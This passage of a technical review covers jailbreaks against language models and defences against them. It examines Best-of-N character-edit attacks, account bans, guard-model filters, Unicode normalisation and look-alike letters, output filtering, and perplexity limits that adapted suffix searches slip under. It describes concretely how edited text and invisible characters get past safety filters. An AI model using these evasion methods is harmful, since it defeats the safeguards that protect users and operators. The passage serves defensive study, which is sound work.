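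Attackers can also make each try more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues put a long text full of example conversations before each edited request to Sonnet. The attack then needed 218 tries to reach an ASR that had taken 6,000 without the added text.

An *account ban* lets even a leaky filter limit the attacker's number of tries. If the filter flags a share f of an attacker's messages, and the bank closes an account at the s-th flag, the attacker gets s/f tries per account on average. With a ban at the third flag, a filter that catches half of the messages allows six tries, and one that catches 1% allows 300. The attacker can then open another account, but at six tries each, 10,000 tries would take about 1,700 accounts. Opening that many is nearly impossible if the chatbot serves only account holders who have proved their identity, and fairly easy if it is on the bank's public website.

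*Monitoring across requests* looks for patterns that are not visible in any single message. An ordinary customer would not ask about rye bread thousands of times in scrambled letters, so the repetition is a strong sign of an attack, even if the filter passes every message. But the monitor has to recognise that the messages are related. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce Best-of-N's variants to a common form by removing differences in case, spacing and special characters, but all 100 versions of each request remained distinct. A monitor would have to compare the messages approximately or by meaning, and would also have to link accounts if the attacker used several.

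All of these measures break the fitted curves' assumption that a system treats the ten-thousandth try exactly like the first. If flagged users get stricter refusals, as OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, each failure can make the next try less likely to succeed. The power law then gives an upper estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

Luo and Han give competing attacks the same number of queries, between 5 and 80, because queries cost money and risk detection. Their results show that a cautious attacker gains little from plain repetition against a well-trained model. On Claude Sonnet 4, the share of successful requests rose only from 5% after 5 tries to 9% after 80.

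### Filters and newer models

Google offers an optional safety filter with the Gemini models, and Hughes and colleagues switched it off, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The 50% figure for Gemini Pro is therefore for the model without this filter. Their reasoning holds for an attacker with a developer account, but not for someone using the bank's chatbot, because only the bank can change that setting.

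The same distinction affects their test of Cygnet, a commercial system that added circuit breakers and undisclosed defences to a Llama model. Ordinary Best-of-N succeeded on only 5% of requests. When the researchers also wrote a special system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), it succeeded on 67%, though one caption in the paper says 86%. A member of the public who can only send messages is much closer to the 5% case.

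Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, used a separate language model as an input filter. It checks each prompt several times for dangerous content or a jailbreak attempt, and a vote to block counts twice as much as a vote to allow. The filter blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published. In a replication on Llama 3 8B, it blocked at least 99.8% of 1,000 successful prompts. With the smaller of two filter models, it also blocked one of 250 ordinary prompts.

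Armstrong and colleagues estimate that this makes Best-of-N about 500 times harder. But 10,000 tries would still be equivalent to 20 against the unprotected model, enough for an ASR of about 25% on the curve fitted to Sonnet. This assumes that the filter's misses are spread evenly over the requests, which nobody has tested. The filter would be far more effective with account bans. An attacker whose messages it nearly always flags would reach a third flag after about three tries, while an ordinary customer, at one false alarm in 250 messages, would reach it after about 750.

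More recent tests show that the attack still works well on small open models without a filter. With 100 tries per request, Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 89 of 100 requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 92 for Qwen2.5 7B and 62 for Gemma 2 9B. The success rate per try was much lower, at only 4% on Gemma.

The closest evidence for frontier models comes from a different attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a test of 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with each request sent in six fixed disguises such as encodings, ciphers and role-play. A panel of judge models confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). At most about 1% and 0.2% of the requests, respectively, succeeded in at least one disguise.

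These rates are very low, but they describe an attacker who makes six tries and doesn't randomize any of them. If every request had a 0.04% chance of success per try, an attacker making 10,000 tries would succeed on 98% of requests. The real figure would be lower because requests vary so much in difficulty, but a six-try test can't show how much lower. None of these studies repeats the 10,000-try attack on a 2026 frontier model.

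Zhang and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B with defences help explain why edits work against a filter. With LlamaGuard-3, a separate filter model, in place, 100 unedited tries succeeded on 5 requests and 100 edited tries on 16. The researchers attribute the difference to the filter judging the same text the same way every time, so repetition gains nothing at that stage, whereas each new edit is another chance to get through. They also tested SAGE, which instructs the main model to judge the request before answering it, so the verdict can change between tries even when the text doesn't. Edits showed no advantage against SAGE, succeeding on 3 requests compared with 7 for plain repetition, a difference small enough to be chance.

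LlamaGuard-3 let through at least one edited version of 53 of the 100 requests, but only 16 requests ended in a harmful answer. Armstrong and colleagues had predicted such a gap, because edits that hide a request from the filter also tend to make it harder for the main model to understand.

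## Filters that read a text differently from the model they protect

The heaviest edits are often not the most dangerous, because an edited request has to pass the filter and still make sense to the main model.

### Success peaks at moderate damage

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on cooking questions with a growing share of wrong letters. The figures in this table are invented.

| Letters changed | Filter passes the text (p) | Model recovers the request (r) | Both, if independent (p × r) | Both, whatever the dependence |
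|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 99% | 2% | 1–2% |
| 10% | 20% | 95% | 19% | 15–20% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 30–50% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 30% | 15–40% |
| 40% | 90% | 15% | 14% | 5–15% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0–3% |

The filter's miss rate climbs to 97%, but joint success peaks at 40% and then falls to 3%. A bank that tested only the filter would conclude that the most garbled prompts were the most dangerous, although almost none of them could get anyone a recipe. It might then work hard to catch them, which would prevent almost no successful attacks.

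Independence is a strong assumption, because among prompts with equally many wrong letters, those that lose their key words are more likely to pass the filter and less likely to make sense to the model. The true share of prompts that do both is therefore probably below p × r, but it must lie between p + r − 1 and the smaller of p and r. For example, if 50 prompts in 100 pass and 80 are readable, at least 30 must both pass and be readable. These limits put the peak at 20% or 30% damage, however the two events depend on each other.

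When people change the wording rather than the characters, the filter can instead be more likely to miss the requests that the model answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guard models on 647 harmful requests, each in versions from soft to blunt. The main model refused 344 of them in blunt wording but answered them in soft wording. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of those 344, and even the strictest guard let through 153. The guards missed most where the model was most willing to answer, so multiplying the filter's miss rate by the model's answer rate, each measured separately, would understate the danger. Testers have to run the filter and the model on the same prompts.

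### How well models read damaged text

The best measurements of r come from tests in which Zhuo and colleagues damaged school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard set, but left the instructions clean. The typo test made a deletion, a replacement, a swap of neighbouring letters and an insertion in each selected word. The shuffle test reordered the letters of each selected word instead. Both tests left numerals and very short words unchanged. A third test put one to three invisible characters after every visible character and every space in the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

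| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, 30% of words | Shuffled, all words | 1 invisible character | 3 invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
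| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Typos in every word defeated all the models, because they destroy letters that shuffling only moves. The effect of other edits depends heavily on the model. Shuffling the letters in every word lowered the score of DeepSeek's reasoning mode by 4 points and Llama's by 58. With a main model like DeepSeek's, r hardly falls as the shuffling gets heavier, so the real danger has no peak and stays close to the filter's miss rate. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably read damaged text better.

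Solving a problem is a stricter test than recognising a request, because a model could guess from "rye" and "bake" that someone wants a bread recipe but needs nearly every word of a mathematics problem to solve it. The length of the text also affects performance. When an irrelevant story, also damaged, came before each problem, Qwen3-30B did better with typos in 30% of words (48% without the story, 58% to 61% with it) but much worse with invisible characters (43% without the story, 5% with the longest one).

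Developers have built guard models on Qwen3-0.6B, the model in the bottom row of the table. A filter built on a model that reads damaged text poorly may be protecting a model that reads it very well.

### What different filters read

A keyword filter compares characters, so if a bank's list contains "bread", then "breqd" passes. The bank could also block words that differ from a listed word by one letter, but it would then block customers who ask for a payment break, because "break" is one letter away from "bread".

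A small classifier scores tokens using patterns it has learned from labelled examples. A misspelled word may produce tokens that resemble nothing in those examples. Hackett and colleagues showed in 2025 that character changes could defeat the guard classifiers they tested. In February 2026, researchers reported that an automated search using only a filter's verdicts had succeeded against deployed classifiers.

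A large guard model is a language model, so it can infer a damaged word from the words around it, much as the main model does. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared fifteen guards on Russian requests in clean and edited form. The edits included swapped characters, inserted symbols and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The table shows error rates in per cent and the median time per verdict for six of the guards.

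| Guard | Misses, clean | Misses, edited | False alarms, clean | False alarms, edited | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 37 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 153 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12 | 31 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 72 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38 | 16 | 7 | 24 | 86 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 14 |

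Within a model family, the larger guard missed fewer harmful requests and raised fewer false alarms on edited text, but took about four times as long. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after editing but raised more false alarms, so it seems to flag edited text more often whether or not it is harmful. Oblakov and colleagues develop HiveTraceGuard-Pro and wrote this test set, so the comparison probably favours their model.

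The overall false alarm rate on clean text is also too low a baseline for measuring the effect of the edits. The clean set has 4,234 harmless requests, but only 450 of them, each paired with a harmful request on a related topic, also appear in edited form. On those 450, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate rose from 5.3% on clean text to 13.9% on edited text in a separate scoring run. Comparing 13.9% with the 1.6% for all clean requests would overstate the effect of the edits, because some of the errors come from harder topics.

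A guard that passes an edited request may have failed to read it, or may have read it and judged it safe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to separate the two in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the guard's internal activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless clean prompts, and then applied it to encoded ones. With invisible characters between the letters, about 8 in 100 harmful prompts on one guard and 7 on the other showed up as harmful inside the guard but still got a "safe" verdict. Better training on verdicts could fix such cases, whereas a guard that can't read the text needs someone to clean it first. (The probe shows only that the information was present, and the guard may have had no way to use it.)

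The probe had no reliable signal for ciphers, and neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts written in them. When the prompts used full-width letters, the wide forms common in East Asian text, one guard blocked 85 in 100 and the other blocked none, though this gap is easy to close.

### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often has several characters for what readers see as the same letter. A normalisation form replaces these variants with a standard version. NFKC, the form most relevant to filters, splits each character into its simplest equivalents, puts accents in a fixed order and recombines letters with their accents. It turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, the single character "ﬁ" into "fi", and a no-break space into a plain space.

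NFKC leaves plain ASCII text alone, so "breqd" and "br3ad" come out unchanged. It also doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this on a detector of AI-written text. Look-alike letters fooled the detector in 41% of cases, with or without NFKC. Mapping them to Latin letters cut the figure to 2%.

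In *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it can remove distinctions that carry meaning. NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25", and a savings rate of "1¼%" into "11⁄4%", or eleven quarters of a percent. These changes make no difference to a filter looking for cooking questions, but they matter for a model that has to answer a customer's question about the savings rate.

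Keeping the normalised copy internal can limit the harm from normalisation. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, uses NFKC only to check whether two passages match, and never stores or shows the result. A safety filter could likewise read a normalised copy and leave the user's text intact, but the filter and the model would then read different texts.

### Mapping look-alike letters

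Unicode Technical Standard 39 defines a test for whether two strings look alike. Roughly, a program computes a "skeleton" of each string by splitting letters from their accents, deleting invisible characters and replacing each remaining character with a standard substitute shared by all its look-alikes. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For example, "bread" is confusable with a copy that uses a Cyrillic "а".

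The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines skeletons for comparing identifiers such as domain names, not for reading. In one of the standard's examples, the digit "1" becomes the letter "l", so the variables x1 and xl in a computer program would become identical. A keyword filter can still find matches if it also converts its keywords to skeletons, but a classifier has learned from ordinary text, which the conversion damages.

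In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) edited both human-written and machine-written English and ran nine detectors of AI text on both. They compared Unicode's full list of 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters with a list of 47 pairs chosen for the expected attack. The full list removed 98% of the substituted characters and the short list 62%, but the full list restored detection no better. It also altered 15% of the clean documents, against 3% for the short list, and raised false alarms on clean human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short list raised them for none. Safety filters may behave differently from these detectors.

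Stripping invisible characters worked almost perfectly in the same test. Inserting them made one detector flag 98% of innocent human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Stripping them brought the rate back to 1%.

A short list helps only against edits that its author expected. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested two cleaners on attacks against models that choose among fixed labels. In one setting, a cleaner designed for other families of attack reduced the success of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 23.7%. Another cleaner, whose author knew the test would include Unicode tricks, reduced it to 1.5%. The order of cleaning steps can also matter, because the Unicode look-alike list and NFKC give different results for 31 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the developer paultendo.

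Mapping look-alike letters to Latin causes the most problems for people who don't write in English. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of letters that look like Latin ones, so mapping turns it into "cop". Replacing Cyrillic letters only inside words that also contain Latin ones avoids this, but misses a word written wholly in look-alikes. Mixed words can also occur without an attacker. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) counted 359 look-alike errors in a test set of scanned Uzbek.

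Invisible characters have legitimate uses too. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, adding an invisible non-joiner changes the meaning from "names of" to "a letter". Some text cleaners also strip accents, which turns German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). A filter may still judge the cleaned text correctly, but a developer should test this in each language.

### Giving both the same text

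If the filter reads a cleaned copy and the model reads the original, the cleaning can create a difference that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the bank's cleaner deletes every Cyrillic letter. A Russian question about bread then reaches the filter as a few spaces and a question mark. The filter passes it, and the model answers the full question.

If the cleaned text goes to both the filter and the main model, they read the same input, but every cleaning error also reaches the main model. A programmer whose code fails because one "a" is Cyrillic needs the model to notice that letter, which it can't do if cleaning has replaced it with a Latin "a". SmoothLLM's random character changes similarly made ordinary answers worse, though careful cleaning changes far less text.

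*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text, raising an alert if cleaning removed control or formatting characters, and logging what it removed. This suits a system that handles several languages, provided an alert leads to a closer check and not an automatic block, because correctly typed Persian can contain formatting characters. The paper also recommends testing whether the tokenisers of the filter and the main model treat unusual characters alike. Even if they do, the filter and the main model may interpret the text differently. For example, cleaning leaves the misspelling "Breqd" unchanged, and a small guard model may be much worse than the main model at recognising the intended word.

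### Training on edited text

No lookup table can reverse typos and shuffled letters, so the filter has to learn to read them. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on eight kinds of edit, applied to both harmful and harmless examples. If they had edited only the harmful ones, the guard could have learned to flag any odd spelling, much as the R2D2 model learned to refuse gibberish suffixes.

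Results were still worse on edited text than on clean text, with misses rising from 4.1% to 12.3% and false alarms on the matched requests rising from 5.3% to 13.9%. Over six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective, reducing one type of error repeatedly increased the other. All these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off. Qwen3Guard 8B had about as few misses on the edited requests and far fewer false alarms.

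The highest false-alarm rate, 26.2%, was for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. This is a common mistake among people who switch between Russian and English. Someone who means to type "привет" (hello) but forgets to switch gets "ghbdtn". A filter with this false-alarm rate would block about a quarter of the harmless messages that contain this mistake.

Small differences between the edits used in training and testing can also greatly affect how many harmful requests a guard misses. An earlier version of the guard was trained on a keyboard conversion that handled six Russian letters differently from the one used in the test, and it missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong layout. After the developers matched the conversions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Because they made both changes at once, the mismatch may explain only part of the drop.

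Cleaning can interfere with training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI text, did better when its developers trained it on raw text and cleaned only the text it later judged. Cleaning the training set had removed the edits they wanted the model to learn.

### False alarms on real traffic

A false-alarm rate depends on which harmless texts the tester chose. In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of one guard wrongly blocked, on average, 6% to 15% of prompts that were safe but likely to trigger a refusal. They blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless user messages from real traffic. WildGuard blocked 45 of the 100 harmless prompts that Zhang, Feng and colleagues used, a set made up entirely of prompts close in topic to harmful ones. A bank could not use any of these figures to predict how often a guard would wrongly block its customers.

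If attacks are rare, most of a filter's blocks are mistaken even when it blocks only a small share of harmless messages. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 harmless messages and 10 forbidden ones a day, and its filter blocks 4% of the harmless messages and 9 of the forbidden ones. Only about 2% of those 409 blocks are correct, so a single block is weak grounds for closing an account.

By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic. Its traffic and rules were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a rate of several per cent is avoidable.

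### Checking the answer

The main model usually answers an attacker's garbled question in ordinary spelling, and it may even restore the question. When 30% of the words had typos in experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, 97% of Qwen3-30B's responses included an attempt at a clean version of the problem, and about two thirds of all responses got that version right. An output filter can then read an answer such as "To bake rye bread, mix the flour" without decoding anything.

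In the invented example, 40% of prompts at the most dangerous level of damage passed the input filter and remained readable. If an output filter missed a quarter of the resulting recipes, the attacker's success rate would fall to 10%. The output filter helps less if the model also disguises its answer.

Safety filters can be worse at detecting harmful answers than harmful requests. Fourteen of the fifteen guards that Oblakov and colleagues compared missed a larger share of harmful answers than of edited harmful requests. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 26% of the answers and 15% of the requests. The exact rates are uncertain because the test contained only 61 harmful answers and presented each one as if a user had written it. *TRACE* (2026) reports the same weakness on a different benchmark. PolyGuard-8B misclassified only about 9% to 10% of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts. On final answers,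 its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect filter, was 30%.

A filter's false alarm rate on answers can vary widely between tests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 4.3% of safe answers in one test and 56% in another, where the answers were replies to jailbreak attempts. Of the 40 false alarms in the second test, 22 were refusals. Blocking a refusal does little harm, since the user gets no answer either way. The other 18 were safe, useful replies.

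A system that filters both the user's messages and the model's answers can wrongly block a harmless exchange at either point. PGuard's versions blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers in real traffic, in addition to the 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless messages. If the two kinds of error are independent, at least one filter would block 6% to 8% of harmless exchanges. In return, an attacker has to get past both filters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Xin and colleagues in which at least one filter caught nearly every jailbreak tested.

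## A threat model that limits how unusual the text may be

The success rate of a character-level attack depends partly on which texts the attacker may submit. Researchers who studied attacks on image models usually limited the size of the change. They took a picture that a model classified correctly and searched for a change that made the model misclassify it, for example without moving any pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. They wanted the change to be too small for a person to see. The changes in a jailbreak can be visible. A customer who sends a bank's chatbot "How do I bqke rye bre;d?" has plainly misspelled the question, but only needs the chatbot to understand it.

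### What the attacker has to preserve

Even for images, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that real attackers need invisible changes. They distinguish five kinds of permitted input:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker starts from a given example, and a person can't tell the changed version from it.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the change may be obvious, but the content must survive.
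- *Non-suspicious input*: anything goes if it looks real to a person.
- *Content-constrained input*: anything goes if it carries a required payload.
- *Unconstrained input*: anything goes.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only by using an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers write their messages from scratch and only need the advertisement to reach the recipient.

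Jailbreaks most resemble spam. The payload is the request, which the main model has to be able to recover. A study of random typos looks more like the content-preserving case because it starts from a fixed list of requests, but a real customer could word the bread question in any way.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make the same argument for text. Someone who wants to post abuse on a website has to get past the detector and still convey the abuse, however many visible changes that takes. Chen and colleagues therefore rank success, preserved meaning and a low number of queries above small changes and fluent wording. They also had people rate, from 0 to 2, how well altered texts kept their harmful meaning. One method that edits characters scored 2.00 on fake reviews and 1.45 on toxic comments at its lighter setting. A method that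 substitutes whole words scored only 0.45 and 0.35. (They call their collection of test data Advbench, but it has nothing to do with the AdvBench requests used in jailbreak research.)

Dropping the limit makes attacks hard to compare. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this to how failure is defined. Labeling a picture a cat is a mistake only if the picture shows something else, so it makes sense to require the attacker's picture to stay close to the original. A harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so there is no original prompt to stay close to. They conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful limit of this kind.

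In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) propose a limit that doesn't require an original text for comparison. The attacker may submit any prompt that isn't too different from ordinary text.

### Counting word pairs

This threat model measures how unusual a text is by its perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a perplexity of 50 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

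An N-gram model gets its probabilities by counting. With N = 2 it is called a bigram model and looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens. If C(v) is the number of times token v occurs in a large body of text, and C(v, w) the number of times w comes directly after it, then

P(w after v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

perplexity = (product of 1/P over all pairs)^(1/number of pairs).

Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to every pair's count, because a pair that never occurred would otherwise have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite.

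Take the bread question and the toy tokeniser that splits "breqd" into br·e·q·d. The table gives invented values of 1/P for each pair.

| Pair | "How do I bake rye bread?" | "How do I bake rye breqd?" |
|---|---|---|
| How, do | 10 | 10 |
| do, I | 10 | 10 |
| I, bake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| bake, rye | 500 | 500 |
| rye, bread | 4 | |
| bread, ? | 50 | |
| rye, br | | 1,000,000 |
| br, e | | 20 |
| e, q | | 10,000 |
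| q, d | | 100,000 |
| d, ? | | 1,000 |

The six values for the correct sentence multiply to 10¹⁰, and the sixth root gives a perplexity of about 46. The nine values for the misspelled one multiply to 10²⁷, and the ninth root gives 1,000, so one wrong letter raises the perplexity by a factor of about 20.

Boreiko and colleagues counted token pairs in a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open text collection, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and Reddit posts. They then took ten million windows of eight consecutive tokens from text left out of the counts, and set the limit at 38,276, the perplexity that 99.9% of these windows stayed below. A prompt is within the limit if every eight-token window in it stays below that figure.

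The window length and the use of token pairs came from a test on 95 suffixes generated by GCG. With pairs and windows of eight tokens, the limit excluded all 95. Counting sequences of three or more tokens worked less well, because even ordinary text contains many such sequences that are missing from the counts.

A prompt fails if any one of its windows fails, so a 99.9% pass rate for windows doesn't guarantee the same rate for prompts. Boreiko and colleagues therefore checked 27,630 whole prompts from a cleaned set of instructions, and about 99.9% of those passed too. But the prompts averaged only 30 tokens. An email of 1,000 tokens has 993 windows, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, 63% of such emails would fail. The real share is probably much lower, because windows overlap and unusual passages cluster, but a test on short instructions doesn't establish the rate for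 long prompts.

### Why not use a language model's perplexity?

Earlier perplexity filters used a neural language model, often the one under attack, so the limit differed from model to model. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) measured the perplexity of 5,000 ordinary user requests under several models and set each model's limit at the value that 90% of the requests stayed below. The limits were 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for Llama 3 70B, 378 for Llama 3 8B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same prompt could be allowed in an attack on Qwen but not in one on Mistral, so a difference in success rates might reflect the limits rather than the models.

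Bigram counts are the same whichever model is under attack. They also take little compute to look up, and anyone can see which pair made a prompt unusual.

The choice of limit also affects how much computation an attack takes. Boreiko and colleagues ran their strongest attack on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. It succeeded on 90% of them without a limit, and on 62% under either the bigram limit or a limit based on Llama 2's own perplexity. But the median attack took 4.5 times as much computation under the Llama 2 limit as under the bigram limit. They argue that a limit that demands so much computation only makes a model look safer, because researchers run out of computing power before they find the attacks. This is a good reason to prefer bigrams for research, but a weaker one for a company choosing a defence, since real attackers have to pay for computation too.

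### Computation as a budget

Boreiko and colleagues report the attacker's effort in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Running time depends on the hardware, and the number of queries ignores the size of the model and any work the attacker does elsewhere. FLOPs include the models that write or judge candidate prompts. The usual estimate for running a model is

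FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of tokens × number of parameters,

and computing gradients costs about twice as much again. A 7-billion-parameter model that handles 600 tokens of prompt and answer therefore uses about 8.4 trillion FLOPs. The median attack in the test without a limit took 3.42 × 10¹⁶, as much as some 4,000 such exchanges.

Counting FLOPs misses work that someone else has already done. As Boreiko and colleagues point out, an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a website uses zero FLOPs. A FLOP count also doesn't replace an attempt budget, because an attacker can do most of a search on a private copy of an open model without any provider noticing.

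*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design new search algorithms and compared them with more than 30 existing ones. Every algorithm had the same FLOP budget and suffix length, with no limit on how unusual the text could be. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety filter from OpenAI. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing algorithm fooled the filter in 47.5% of cases and the best new one in 80%. The equal budgets make this a fair comparison of the finished algorithms, but they don't include the agents' work in developing them, which took 100 rounds of trial and revision per run.

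### Five attacks under the same limit

Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 HarmBench requests. Every model had a safety system prompt. The attacker could see the model's parameters but couldn't write the start of the answer or alter the chat template.

The attacks included GCG, which uses gradients to search for a suffix, and PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request. PRS also searches for a suffix, but it makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, and it wraps the request in a ready-made template. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. AutoDAN varies and recombines a readable text placed before the request, with help from a language model.

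Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to discard candidates that broke the limit as it searched. They also restricted PRS to choosing from common token pairs. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No limit, average | Limit, not adapted, average | Limit, adapted, average | Adapted, Llama 2 7B | Adapted, Llama 3.1 8B | Adapted, Gemma 7B | Adapted, Starling 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
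| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 | 63 | 96 | 45 | 96 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 7 | 14 | 56 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 64 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 51 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 15 |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG under the limit without adaptation, but the ten results behind it average 0.9%.)

The limit seems to stop PRS and GCG almost completely until the attacks are adapted to it, after which PRS recovers nearly all of its success and GCG most of it. Anyone who tested only the original attacks would have concluded that searched suffixes were no longer a problem.

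Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks found by search clearly outperform attacks written by language models, even under a limit that should favour fluent writing. The evidence is strong for PRS, which beat every other attack on every model. It is weaker for GCG, which beat AutoDAN by 5 points on average but lost to it on Starling and, by 20 points, on Gemma 2 2B. Some of PRS's success may also come from the template around each request, which PRS didn't have to search for.

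Many of the low ASRs are too uncertain to rank. An attacker without a limit can submit everything that a limited attacker can, so a limit should never raise the ASR. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that breaks this rule "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of incomplete testing. A few results here break it, such as BEAST, which rose from 3% to 5% on Llama 2 7B under the limit, and PAIR, which rose from 2% to 5% on Llama 3.2 1B. Each difference is fewer than ten requests out of 300. In a check against human labels, the judge also counted 4% of harmless responses as successes, and this error rate could account for much of an ASR of 2% to 5%.

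The attacks written by language models were also rather weak. PAIR and AutoDAN both used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports much higher figures on Qwen2.5-7B with ten queries per request: 57% for PAIR, 76% for TAP (a version of PAIR that explores several lines of revision) and 45% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The target and requests were different, so these figures don't overturn the ranking, but they make it doubtful that it holds for attackers with better models.

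A perplexity filter left all three of those figures unchanged, whereas Llama Guard 3, which judges a prompt's content, cut them to 32%, 33% and 10%. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 tests with fluent jailbreaks, 346 of which succeeded. A limit on unusual text is therefore a poor defence against readable prompts. That doesn't make it a bad rule for comparing attacks, because such a rule doesn't have to protect the model.

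### Do the attacks need rare pairs?

Because the model consists of counts, Boreiko and colleagues could look up every pair in the successful prompts. On Llama 2 7B, many of the pairs in the original PRS attack never occurred in Dolma. The adapted GCG attack contained far more pairs typical of Reddit, and fewer typical of code, than Dolma as a whole. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that effective attacks exploit pairs that are rare or absent in real text.

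The rare pairs may partly be a by-product of the search, since a program that tries tokens from the whole vocabulary will mostly combine tokens that rarely occur together, whether or not that helps. The adapted attacks are a better test of whether rare pairs help, because they couldn't use the rarest ones. PRS's success rate fell by 19 points on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 63%, but by only 1 point on Llama 3.1 8B and 7 points on average. Rare pairs seem to matter on some models, but most of PRS's successes didn't need them.

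The original PRS attack already used fairly common pairs on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Llama 3.1's developers may have trained the model to resist gibberish, which would push a search towards more natural text.

A suffix can stay within the limit and still be unreadable. The adapted PRS suffixes on Llama 2 7B had a median perplexity of 36,045, just under the threshold of 38,276, compared with 12 million before adaptation. In the paper's example, the adapted suffix consists mostly of ordinary English words in an order that makes no sense. A bigram model scores only adjacent pairs, so it can't detect that the text as a whole is meaningless.

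### What the limit does to misspelled text

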